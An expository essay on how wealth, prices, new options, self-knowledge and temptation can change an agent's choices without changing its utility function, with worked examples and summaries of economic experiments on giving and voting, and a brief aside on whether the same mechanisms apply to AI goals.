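# How options, self-knowledge and conflicting desires change an agent's motivations

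## What it means for an agent's values to change

People's values appear to change over a lifetime, but philosophers and economists disagree about how much they really do. Consider Ruth, who wants to live comfortably and to help strangers. While she is poor, she spends all her earnings on rent, food and heating. Some years later, she earns several times as much and gives a fifth of it to charities. Money may have made her more generous, or she may have cared about strangers just as much when she was poor but put her own basic needs first. Her spending is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what has to stay the same for her values to count as unchanged.

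### Desire, utility and expected utility

A desire is a state of mind that inclines a person to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea: she tends to make herself a cup, dislikes being without one and finds her thoughts returning to it. The most widely held theory treats only the first of these as essential, defining a desire for something as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or reward-based learning, and some require only that enough of these features be present. A known weakness of the action-based theory is that it wrongly counts a nervous tennis player as wanting to double-fault if he tends to serve in a way he believes will produce one. It is still the theory closest to decision theory, which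 also ties wanting to choosing.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the example on the online reference page *utility function*, an agent assigns 8 to eating chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. Multiplying every number by ten, or adding three to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so two functions that differ only in this way count as the same.

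Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o that action a might lead to. A gamble with an even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, which is less than the 5 of getting vanilla for certain. If the agent learns that the chance of chocolate is 70 per cent, the gamble's expected utility rises to 5.6 and she switches to it, though she likes each flavour as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that theorists use the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility both as advice and as a description of how people actually choose.

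A terminal desire (philosophers often say "intrinsic") is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates both with a trip to buy orange juice. The shopper wants the juice because it tastes good, and wants to open the car door only because the car will take her to the shop. If she learns that the juice aisle is empty, the expected utility of the trip falls, but she likes juice as much as before. A desire can also be both terminal and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

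Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of something adds. A second blanket on a cold night adds less than the first did, and economists expect the same of most goods. If the utility of income is its natural logarithm, an extra $1,000 adds about 0.095 at an income of $10,000 and about 0.010 at $100,000. The economist Alfred Marshall stated this law of diminishing marginal utility on the condition that there is no time for "any alteration in the character or tastes of the man himself" (quoted in Stigler and Becker's 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*). Each extra dollar therefore adds less utility even though the person's utility function stays the same.

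A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Someone trying to sleep while a drunk shouts in the street may want to yell at him, but also want not to act on that desire because he fears the drunk will throw a rock through the window. This second-order desire is instrumental. A smoker who would prefer not to like smoking also has a second-order desire.

### Four things called "a change of values"

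In ordinary speech "her values have changed" can refer to her choices, her instrumental desires, her priorities or her utility function.

| What changes | Example | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | A shopper who likes pears best buys apples after the price of pears doubles | Same |
| Instrumental desires | A buyer loses interest in fluoride toothpaste when she stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities | Same |
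| Priorities | Ruth gives nothing when poor and a fifth of her income when richer | Possibly the same |
| The utility function | A driver who took a route only to reach the shop becomes fond of the drive itself | Different |

The toothpaste example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which also sets out the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of such changes. In this model, the utility of buying the toothpaste is the average utility of all the possible worlds in which the agent buys it, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Suppose a world with sound teeth is worth 10 to her and a world with cavities 0, and she thinks fluoride raises her chance of sound teeth from 60 to 90 per cent. Fluoride toothpaste is then worth 9 and the plain kind 6. When she stops believing that fluoride helps, both are worth 6 and the preference disappears. The worlds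 keep their values of 10 and 0, as Jeffrey's model requires. Beliefs can also change a desire when they aren't about the means to an end. A lottery player wants to win a trip to Florida more if she expects good weather there, although winning has no effect on the weather.

An agent's priorities are how she actually divides her resources between her desires in a given situation. They depend on both her utility function and her situation, so a change in either can shift them. Whether the same utility function leads her to give nothing at a low income and a fifth of her income at a high one depends on how fast the marginal utility of comfort falls compared with that of helping.

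Changes in the utility function itself are the hardest to establish. The economists Stigler and Becker proposed that researchers treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain every change in behaviour by differences in prices or incomes. They test this on Marshall's example of a listener whose taste for good music grows the more he hears. They suppose that he values music appreciation, which he produces from time and listening skill. Every hour of listening adds to his skill, so later hours yield more appreciation than earlier ones. Appreciation then takes less time to produce, and he consumes more of it. His behaviour changes even though his utility function stays the same. Stigler and Becker concede that their general thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are.

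Other evidence suggests that tastes do change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to appetites that vary with blood sugar and hormones, to people's memories of having liked different things as children, and to self-restraint, which is hard to understand unless the desires a person restrains can change. If Anyone Builds It adds the example of people who once thought slavery was no concern of theirs, because the enslaved were outsiders, and later decided that it mattered. These people seem to have changed whom they ultimately cared about. A defender of fixed tastes could attribute each case to a deeper desire that stayed the same, perhaps for pleasure or a clear conscience, but any change can be explained this way, so the explanation predicts nothing. The claim that someone's utility function stayed fixed has content only if one can write the function down beforehand and then check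 whether it fits the new behaviour.

### Two readings of "utility function"

Theorists also disagree about what a utility function represents. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist can model him with a utility function that ranks coffee above no coffee, and a high probability that the café has some. A behaviourist treats the function and the probability as a convenient summary of what Franz does and would do, while a mentalist takes them to describe real states of his mind that caused him to go. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically adopt the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one.

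If a utility function summarizes an agent's choices, it has stayed fixed when one function fits all of those choices, early and late. Economists test for this with a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent who picks X when Y is available should never reject X for Y in another set of options that contains both. Ruth's choices so far satisfy this rule. When she was poor, she could not afford the mixture of comfort and giving that she chose later, so her early choices are no evidence that she ranked it low. Suppose she loses her job and falls back to her old income, with prices and her beliefs about what charities achieve unchanged. If she again gives nothing, one function fits her whole history. If she still gives a fifth, then, leaving aside exact ties, no single function over comfort and help can fit both periods, and on this reading her values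 have changed.

If a utility function describes something in the mind, "the function stayed fixed" means that Ruth cares about comfort and about strangers as much as she ever did. This can be false even when her choices look perfectly consistent. Perhaps she was indifferent to strangers when she was poor and learned to care from friends she made later. If only one decision is recorded at each income, a single function still fits her choices but misdescribes her. An observer who goes by behaviour alone can also see a change of values where there is none. A parent may do less for a child when sleepy or in a low mood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such dips to how effectively the desire controls action at that moment, not to how much the parent wants the child to do well.

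Dietrich and List defend mentalism partly because choices alone often don't settle which explanation is right. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company, and each hypothesis entails the same behaviour at the table. Asking him, or observing him in other situations, could show which is right. Dietrich and List also argue that economists have no special reason to treat preferences and beliefs as fictions, since the best theories of economic choice posit them, and physicists accept the particles that their own best theories posit.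 A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly argues that if utility only measures the preferences that choices reveal, it cannot explain what caused the choices.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and a theory of consistent choice covers all of these without assumptions about their psychology. Researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons. Thoma also argues that decision theory needs preferences over very detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not late, with enough left for the flatmate. Everyday explanations cite only a desire for coffee, and it is often implausible that the chooser had the detailed preference in mind.

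According to Okasha, the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents choose, while the behaviourist reading is indispensable for saying how they should choose. Whether Ruth has become more generous is a descriptive question about her mind, so the mentalist reading applies. The consistency test is still useful because an outsider can run it, but passing it does not prove that she cared about strangers all along.

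### What can change while the function stays fixed

Three things can change an agent's choices, instrumental desires and priorities without changing her utility function. The first is her options and wealth. An agent's option set, or menu, is everything she could choose at a given moment. Ruth's grew because her income rose.

Conflict between desires can also change an agent's motivations. Ruth's desire for comfort and her desire to help compete for the same money. They may settle into an equilibrium, a division of the money that neither desire can shift alone. New circumstances can change that division even if Ruth has neither gained nor lost a desire.

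The last is self-knowledge. Someone who thinks she loves orange juice may find that she dislikes most brands. *If Anyone Builds It* describes her discovery in two ways. Either juice was only ever a means to a delicious flavour, or she was uncertain about her own utility function and has now learned more about it. On both descriptions, she now wants something different at the shop, though her underlying taste is the same. Learning of this kind may or may not ever bring her to a reflective equilibrium, in which further reflection no longer changes her values.

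Whether these sources of change would operate in an artificial mind is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what "utility function" means. If it means a summary of a system's choices, then any system that chooses consistently has one, whatever happens inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists attribute preferences to humans and perhaps to higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, can accept that a machine has desires if some of its internal states play the role of desires.

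Some people grow kinder as they learn more and reflect on themselves. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats this as a contingent fact about humans. On that argument, an AI whose single overriding goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making them as it grew smarter, and would have no reason to swap that goal for friendship or justice. The example assumes a single goal, but a machine with several competing desires could behave more as Ruth does, dividing its resources very differently after a gain in wealth or knowledge even though its utility function stayed the same.

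## Greater wealth with an unchanged utility function

Ruth gave nothing to charity when she was poor and a fifth of her income when she was richer. One fixed utility function can produce both choices. Let c be the amount of comfort she buys, h the amount of help she buys for strangers, and W her wealth. A unit of either costs 1, so c + h = W. Suppose her utility function is

U = ln(c) + 0.5 ln(h + 20)

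The 20 can stand for help that strangers already get from others. Because of it, Ruth's first unit of help adds only modest utility, while her first units of comfort add a great deal.

### Income and price effects

One more unit of comfort adds about 1/c to Ruth's utility, and one more unit of help adds about 0.5/(h + 20). Whenever one of these is larger, she gains by moving money towards it. She has nothing left to gain when they are equal, which happens when c = 2h + 40. Putting this into c + h = W gives

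h = (W − 40)/3

With a wealth of 40 she buys no help, with 100 she buys 20 units, and with 400 she buys 120. Below 40 the formula gives a negative amount, which she can't buy, so she spends everything on comfort. At a wealth of 20, for example, another unit of comfort would add 0.05 to her utility and a first unit of help only 0.025.

Economists call this kind of change, in which the buyer gets richer and prices stay the same, an income effect. Help is a luxury good for Ruth, meaning that it takes a larger share of her spending as her wealth rises. Her giving goes from nothing to 20 per cent of her wealth and then to 30 per cent, and the share approaches a third without ever reaching it.

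A change in price can have a similar result. Suppose a donor offers to pay half the cost of any help Ruth buys, so that a unit costs her 0.5. She now divides her money so that c = h + 20, which gives h = (W − 20)/1.5. At a wealth of 40, where she used to give nothing, she buys 13.3 units of help for 6.7. She gives because help has become cheap compared with comfort, which economists call a substitution effect, although her neighbours might think she had become kinder. She isn't richer in any useful sense, since the 40 units of comfort she used to buy still cost 40.

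At a wealth of 100, both effects operate. The donor's offer raises Ruth's purchases from 20 units of help to 53.3. Her old basket of 80 units of comfort and 20 of help would now cost 90, so the offer also leaves her 10 better off. Without that 10, she would buy 46.7 units of help at the lower price. Of the 33.3 extra units, 6.7 therefore come from being richer and the rest from the lower price.

Now take Tom, whose utility function is

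U = ln(c + 20) + 0.5 ln(h)

Tom has 20 units of comfort that he doesn't pay for, perhaps because he lives in a house his parents left him. The same calculation gives h = (W + 20)/3.

| Wealth | Ruth's help | Ruth's share | Tom's help | Tom's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 40 | 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 140 | 35% |

Tom buys more help as he grows richer, but he gives away a shrinking share of his wealth, so for him comfort is the luxury. Ruth and Tom both put a weight of 0.5 on help, and both have diminishing marginal utility for each good. Their utility functions differ only in where the constant of 20 appears. Greater wealth therefore makes agents kinder under some utility functions but not others. An agent who wants only comfort shows no shift, because she spends all her wealth on it however rich she is.

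### Stable tastes and Becker's thesis

Ruth's case is a small application of the method Stigler and Becker recommend, which is to hold tastes fixed and look for a change in prices or incomes. They apply it even to much less promising cases, such as heroin addiction. In their account, a heroin user wants euphoria and produces it from heroin. Past use has made him worse at producing it, so each unit now takes more heroin. If his demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes are the same as before he started. They give a similar explanation of why old people change their habits less than young people when a country develops. New skills take time to learn, and the old have fewer years left to benefit from them.

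A familiar objection to the heroin case is that economists can make fixed tastes fit any behaviour, since euphoria has no market price and nobody can measure a user's skill at producing it. Stigler and Becker partly accept this, calling their own hypothesis "trivial" because it is only an instruction to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible.

Their particular explanations are less vulnerable than the general thesis, because some of them imply predictions that could fail. A tax on a drug should reduce addicts' use only a little if the addiction is harmful in their sense, meaning that past use makes the desired effect more costly to produce. A tax should reduce use a lot if past use makes the effect cheaper to produce, as with listening to music. Ruth's utility function can also be tested, since it implies that she will buy 13.3 units of help at half price when her wealth is 40,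 and it is wrong if she buys none.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) offers a way to sort the cases. It compares three models of how preferences change with Becker's thesis, the claim that fixed and universal tastes can explain behaviour in general. In classical conditioning, all changes come from new information, and the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in her prior beliefs, the beliefs she brings to new information. Generalised conditioning also allows changes in her fundamental desires.

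Suppose Ruth starts giving more to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. If she does so because she has become wealthier, no form of conditioning is needed to explain it, since only what she can afford has changed. If she has read that nets protect more children than she thought, classical conditioning is enough. If she has come to trust what charities report, her prior beliefs have changed, and Jeffrey conditioning is needed. If her beliefs are the same but she cares more about the children, only generalised conditioning can explain the change, and Becker's thesis is false in her case.

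This classification answers part of the objection. A defender of fixed tastes now has to say which of Ruth's beliefs changed, and an observer can ask her about them. But the classification doesn't tell the observer what to conclude if her answers are unreliable. The agent's own part in the change may not fit the classification either. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats a change of preference as a judgement in which the agent makes up her mind, not as a mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change.

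### Giving at different prices

This applies to real generosity only if people's giving fits some utility function. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested whether it does. In a series of decisions, 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. The tokens were worth different amounts to the two people. If a token was worth three points to the student and one to her partner, she gave up three points for every point her partner received, so the price of giving was 3. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters randomly chose one of each student's decisions to carry out.

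| Price of giving | Tokens to divide | Average passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 3.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 40 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 12.7 | 21% |
| 1 | 60 | 14.6 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 19.4 | 32% |
| 0.33 | 40 | 12.8 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 14.8 | 37% |

Only the 34 students in the last session faced the prices of 4 and 0.25. On average the students gave more when giving was cheaper, as Ruth does, but individuals responded in very different ways. About 6 per cent always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, so they passed everything when the price was below 1 and nothing when it was above. Another 14 per cent always gave both people equal payoffs. These students gave up fewer tokens when giving was cheaper, because fewer were needed to make the payoffs equal. With 40 tokens, a student of this type passes 30 when the price is 3 and only 10 when it is a third.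 About 23 per cent were perfectly selfish and kept everything at every price.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. If a student's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she prefers division A to division B, she must not choose B when her budget would have covered A with something left over. For budgets like these, choices that satisfy the axiom are exactly those that a well-behaved utility function could have produced. Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency rules, but most did so only slightly. Only three had violations that would take more than a 5 per cent adjustment of their budgets to remove.

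The result would mean little if almost any pattern of choices satisfied the axioms, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these simulated people, 78 per cent violated the axioms on the eight budgets that most students faced, and about 95 per cent did on the eleven budgets of the last session. The students were far more consistent than this. Andreoni and Miller also used their estimated utility functions to predict behaviour in other experiments. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which each player did better by defecting whatever the other did, players cooperated 20 per cent of the time, and the functions predicted between 6 and 22 per cent. This partly answers the objection that a utility function can be made to fit anything after the fact.

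The experiment provides much better evidence about price than about wealth. At a price of 1, the students gave away about 24 per cent of $6 and 23 per cent of $10, but a difference of $4 is hardly a change in wealth. The type of function that Andreoni and Miller fitted also makes the share given independent of the size of the budget, so it could not represent Ruth's rising share or Tom's falling one. Each session lasted about an hour, so the students' consistency is no evidence that their concern for others would stay the same for years.

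### Envelopes in rich and poor households

Effort and expense reduce helping outside the laboratory too. In a field experiment with lost letters, *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts* reports that people were about half as likely to return a letter when doing so probably meant going to a post office and buying a stamp. People in poorer neighbourhoods also returned fewer letters.

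Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, designed an experiment that could separate some of the possible reasons for such a gap. They deliberately misdelivered envelopes in a medium-sized Dutch city, 180 to rich households with an average wealth of about €2.5 million and 180 to poor households with an average of about €27,000. The residents did not know they were in an experiment. They could see through the semi-transparent paper that the envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use.

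| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |

A fixed utility function predicts part of this pattern. If the utility of wealth is its logarithm, an extra euro adds about 92 times as much utility at the poor households' average wealth as at the rich households' average. The poor should therefore be more tempted to keep the banknote, even if both groups care equally about the grandson. When the envelope held cash, the return rate fell by 20 percentage points in poor households and by 9 in rich ones. The difference between those two falls was not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports this prediction.

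The timing of paydays gives better evidence. Dutch employers and benefit offices usually pay in the last week of the month. In poor households the return rate dropped by about 8 percentage points with each week since the last payday, while in rich households it showed no trend. Poor people are unlikely to care less about a stranger's grandson three weeks after payday than one week after it, so shortage of money is a more natural explanation. The shortage could make a few euros more valuable to them, or cause worry that leaves less attention for other people's post.

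After Andreoni and colleagues allowed for the contents of the envelope, the time since payday and the distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely than poor ones to return an envelope with a transfer card, which was worthless to anyone but the grandson. Several simple explanations did not account for this gap. All but one of 85 control letters posted in the same neighbourhoods arrived, so postal workers in poor areas were not keeping them. In a survey of 45 tenants in social housing, 89 per cent knew that they could return a letter by dropping it into a public mailbox. The return rate in poor households barely rose when the postcard said that the grandson was waiting for social housing and struggling with bills.

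The researchers say they can't identify the cause of the remaining gap from their data. Rich and poor households also differ in education and social status, and they may differ in how much they care about strangers. The experiment compares different households at one time, so it doesn't show whether a poor household would return more letters if it became rich. It therefore doesn't settle Ruth's case, where the question is whether one person's utility function stayed the same. Later evidence on whether people become more moral as they grow richer has the same limitation.

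### Values as luxury goods in voting

Voting allows a different test, because a voter's material interests and her values can favour opposite parties. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, model a voter's utility as

U = [1 − w(y)] M + w(y) P

Here y is the logarithm of the voter's income. M is her material utility, which rises as economic policy gets closer to what suits someone at her income. P is her utility from seeing policy match her values. The weight w(y) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with income, so a richer voter gives more weight to her values and less to her material utility.

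Enke and colleagues point out that the diminishing marginal utility of money is not always enough to make values weigh more as income rises. A richer voter cares less about each dollar but has more dollars at stake in economic policy. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel. A 1 per cent tax takes $200 from someone who earns $20,000 a year and $2,000 from someone who earns $200,000. The richer person loses ten times as many dollars, but each is worth a tenth as much to her, so both lose about 0.01 in utility. Values gain weight with income in this way only if the marginal utility of money falls faster than it does with logarithmic utility.

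Enke and colleagues leave open whether the weight w(y) reflects diminishing marginal utility or something else. A behaviourist can say that the voter's utility function stays fixed as she grows richer, because one formula covers every income. For a mentalist, that depends on why the weight rises. If the voter has simply come to care more about her values, her utility function has changed, and the formula only describes how.

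To measure the weights directly, Enke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 American voters. Respondents chose the statements closest to their views on five economic issues, such as the minimum wage and health care, and five social issues, such as abortion and immigration. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would affect their vote. Moving from the lowest income category (below $10,000) to the highest ($150,000 or more) was associated with an increase from 8.4 to 9.5 points for each social issue, which the paper reports as a 13 per cent rise. Together, the five social issues went from 42 to about 47 of the 100 points. The effect is statistically solid but modest, and income alone explained almost none of the variation between respondents. The sample came from an online platform and was not nationally representative.

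Enke and colleagues found a more striking pattern in voting data, using about 18,000 responses to American election surveys from 1988 to 2020 and a smaller survey on moral values and the 2016 election. In both, rich moral liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. Both votes go against the voter's material interests if, as the model assumes, the Republican economic platform suits the rich. A model with fixed weights implies that any voter, however liberal, would become more likely to vote Republican as her income rose. But in the 2016 data, among the most morally liberal quarter of respondents, higher income went with slightly less Republican voting.

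These correlations compare different people, and income is related to many other things in a voter's life. They fit the idea that values matter more when money is less pressing, but they don't suggest that the values get better. Enke and colleagues say explicitly that they measure whether values are liberal or conservative, not whether they are good or bad. Among moral conservatives, higher income went with considerably more Republican voting, so money seems to have strengthened the influence of whatever values people already had.

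### When selfish wants fill up first

Researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano argue that as people become much wealthier, their selfish wants are satisfied before their altruistic ones. Someone rich enough would run out of ways to benefit from spending more on herself, because one person can eat only so many meals. Most of her wealth would be left for others, and a very large number of strangers would still need help.

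Ruth's utility function doesn't support this conclusion. However rich she becomes, she spends at least two thirds of her money on comfort. The argument needs the marginal utility of comfort to fall faster than the marginal utility of help. The following function has that property:

U = −1/c + 0.01 ln(h)

An extra unit of comfort now adds about 1/c² to utility, and an extra unit of help adds 0.01/h. Setting these equal gives h = 0.01c². Someone with a wealth of 11 buys 10 units of comfort and 1 of help, so she gives away 9 per cent. With a wealth of 200, she gives away half. With 11,000, she buys 1,000 units of comfort and 10,000 of help, giving away 91 per cent. Someone with a weak concern for others can therefore give away most of a fortune, provided that the marginal utility of helping falls more slowly than that of everything else she wants.

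Greater wealth could also reduce the share an agent gives away. Some people's altruism has a limited object, such as a school in the village where they grew up. With U = ln(c) − 1/h, the marginal value of help (h) falls faster than that of comfort (c), and the agent chooses h equal to the square root of c. When the agent can buy 100 units of comfort, it buys 10 of help. When it can buy 10,000 units of comfort, it buys only 100 of help, so the share given away drops from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends on a factual claim about which human desires can be satisfied, and how quickly.

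Status goods are the main difficulty for that claim. A certain quantity of food satisfies a want for food, but whether a person's want to stand above her neighbours is satisfied depends on what they have. Stigler and Becker model a person's social distinction as the sum of her own contribution, through fashionable clothes or a prestigious job, and a contribution D from her social environment. D falls when other people spend more on distinction, because distinction is scarce and one person's gain is largely another's loss.

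Ruth's formula covers this case if distinction replaces help. If she spends s on distinction and D replaces the old 20, she chooses s = (W − 2D)/3. With a wealth of 400 and D = 20, she spends 120 and enjoys 140 units of distinction. If her neighbours' spending pushes D down to −100, she spends 200, half her wealth, and ends up with only 100 units. Stigler and Becker accordingly expect each person's spending on distinction to rise more when everyone's income rises than when only her own does. Growth in general wealth would then not satisfy these wants, and might intensify the competition.

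There is experimental evidence that some people care enough about relative standing to pay for it. In the last session of their experiment, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person had and let one student in each pair choose what a token was worth to both of them, from 0 to 10 cents. Choosing less than 10 cents reduced both people's earnings. Eight of the 34 students did this at least once, mostly when their partner was due to get far more than they were. For example, a student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could choose 6 cents, which cut her own earnings from $1 to 60 cents and her partner's from $13 to $7.80. Jealousy was the exception, though, since 88 per cent of all choices were at the maximum.

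Competition for status can benefit other people instead of taking resources from them. Stigler and Becker list giving to approved charities among the ways to gain distinction, and a rich man who wants a hospital named after him may pay to build one. How much strangers benefit when he gets richer depends on what his peers admire, since he would spend the money on a larger yacht if they admired yachts.

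People pursuing selfish wants can also harm others before those wants are fully satisfied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to aim at the same good future, notes that people eat vastly more meat than they used to, and that factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Meat eaters mostly want cheap food and have no wish to make animals suffer. Their wants may be modest compared with a billionaire's, but satisfying them has greatly harmed the animals.

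Greater wealth can also lead people to spend more on ideals that are unselfish but harm others. Forethought argues that people with different moral views agree today partly because goods such as health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once they have plenty of these, they will turn to what they value for its own sake. They may then want very different things, some of which could be terrible for others. Suppose a man wants comfort and also wants heretics punished, and his utility function is −1/c + 0.01 ln(h), with h now standing for punishment. At a wealth of 11 he spends 9 per cent of it on punishment, and at 11,000 he spends 91 per cent.

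## How new options change what an agent chooses and wants

Ruth could already buy a little comfort or help, and more money let her buy larger amounts of both. A new kind of option can change which of the old options an agent picks, even if she never takes the new one. For example, a diner might skip dessert when the restaurant offers only a small one, but order the small one when it also offers a large one. Her budget is the same both times, and no single ranking of her options fits both choices.

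Such choices violate Chernoff's condition, which Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) describe in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. Under this condition, an agent who picks X over Y from a small menu must not pick Y from a larger menu that still contains X. People can violate it for several reasons, most of which don't require any change in their utility functions, although the condition is even weaker than the weak axiom of revealed preference and it is hard at first to see how a sensible person could violate it.

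### Learning from the menu

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a person who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance instead offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she turns down both and stays at home, because she has learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine.

Expected utility can reproduce her choices. Suppose tea with an ordinary host is worth 6 to her, tea with a drug user is worth −10, and staying at home is worth 0. She first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he uses drugs, so the expected utility of tea is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4, and she accepts. Suppose half of all drug users would offer a guest cocaine, but only one in a hundred other people would. After the offer, the probability that he uses drugs rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. The expected utility of tea drops to about −7.6, so she stays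 at home, although her utilities for the three outcomes have not changed.

An extra option can also make an old one more attractive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell a story by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa about a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu has only fish and steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. The customer switches to steak because he believes only good restaurants serve snails, and a mediocre one would ruin a steak.

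The dinner guest who takes the medium apple only when there is a larger one on the tray needs a different explanation. He learns nothing about the apples from the tray, but his rule of politeness refers to the other options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore distinguish menu-dependent information from menu-dependent criteria. The tea drinker would also have refused the plain invitation if a friend had told her about her host's habits, but nothing a friend could tell the guest about a medium apple would have the same effect on him.

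Serious moral criteria can depend on the menu of options. Suppose an arbitrator is settling a dispute between two people who could each get at most 10, and awards them 5 each. A new restriction then limits the first person to at most 5. The old award would now give her the most she could get, while the second person would still fall 5 short of 10. An arbitrator who thinks both sides should share the disappointment might move to 4 and 6. He rejected that award when it was available before, but he has applied the same idea of fairness both times.

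Theorists can restore consistency by describing the options more fully. "Tea with a man who offers cocaine" and "tea with a man who doesn't" then count as different options, as do "the largest apple" and "an apple that isn't the largest". Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to do this in general, but argue that it doesn't answer Sen's main point. Sen holds that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Observers who split options finely enough can make any behaviour look consistent, so they need evidence of what the agent cares about before deciding which differences to count. This is a further problem for the behaviourist reading of "utility function".

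### Temptation and the cost of resisting it

The dessert case involves a conflict within the agent. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model a person who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may avoid the craving by going to a vegetarian restaurant. If she ends up somewhere that serves both, she may order the vegetarian dish anyway, at the cost of some effort. Their formula for the value of a menu A is

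U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are over all the options on the menu, written x in the first and y in the second. u(x) is how good x is by the agent's own considered standards, which is also how much she would value having x as her only option. v(x) is how tempting x is. She picks the option with the highest u(x) + v(x). The effort of self-control is the temptation of the most tempting option minus the temptation of the one she picks, so picking the most tempting option takes no effort.

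Take a diner with the following utilities.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| No dessert | 10 | 0 |
| Small dessert | 7 | 2 |
| Large dessert | 0 | 6 |

The sums are 10, 9 and 6, so she skips dessert whichever desserts are on the menu. If the menu has no desserts, her evening is worth 10. Adding the small dessert reduces that to 8, because she has to resist a temptation of 2, and adding the large one as well reduces it to 4. She would therefore pay to eat somewhere without desserts, even though she never orders one. In this model, an added temptation can make an agent worse off, but it can't make her switch from one existing option to another, because each option's sum is the same on every menu.

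Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, change one assumption. In their model, each further step away from temptation is harder than the last, so the cost of self-control rises faster than the temptation resisted. One cost function with this property is

cost of x = (max v − v(x))²/4

With only the small dessert on the menu, skipping it takes 2²/4 = 1 unit of effort and leaves the diner with 9. Eating it would give her 7, so she skips it. When the menu also has the large dessert, skipping both takes 6²/4 = 9 units and leaves her with 1. Choosing the small dessert now takes 4²/4 = 4 units, because she has to resist the large one, and leaves her with 3. The large one takes no effort but is worth 0. She orders the small dessert, although u and v have not changed.

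| Menu | Choice and value in Gul and Pesendorfer's model | Choice and value with the squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| No dessert | Nothing, 10 | Nothing, 10 |
| No dessert or small | Nothing, 8 | Nothing, 9 |
| No dessert or large | Nothing, 4 | Nothing, 1 |
| No dessert, small or large | Nothing, 4 | Small dessert, 3 |

The third row implies that if the kitchen runs out of small desserts, the diner goes back to eating nothing but is worse off than if she had eaten the small one. On one menu the small dessert tempts her, and on another it gives her an easier way to avoid the large one. When she orders it, she cares about her diet as much as ever and is making the best compromise she can, though a friend who saw her might think she had stopped caring.

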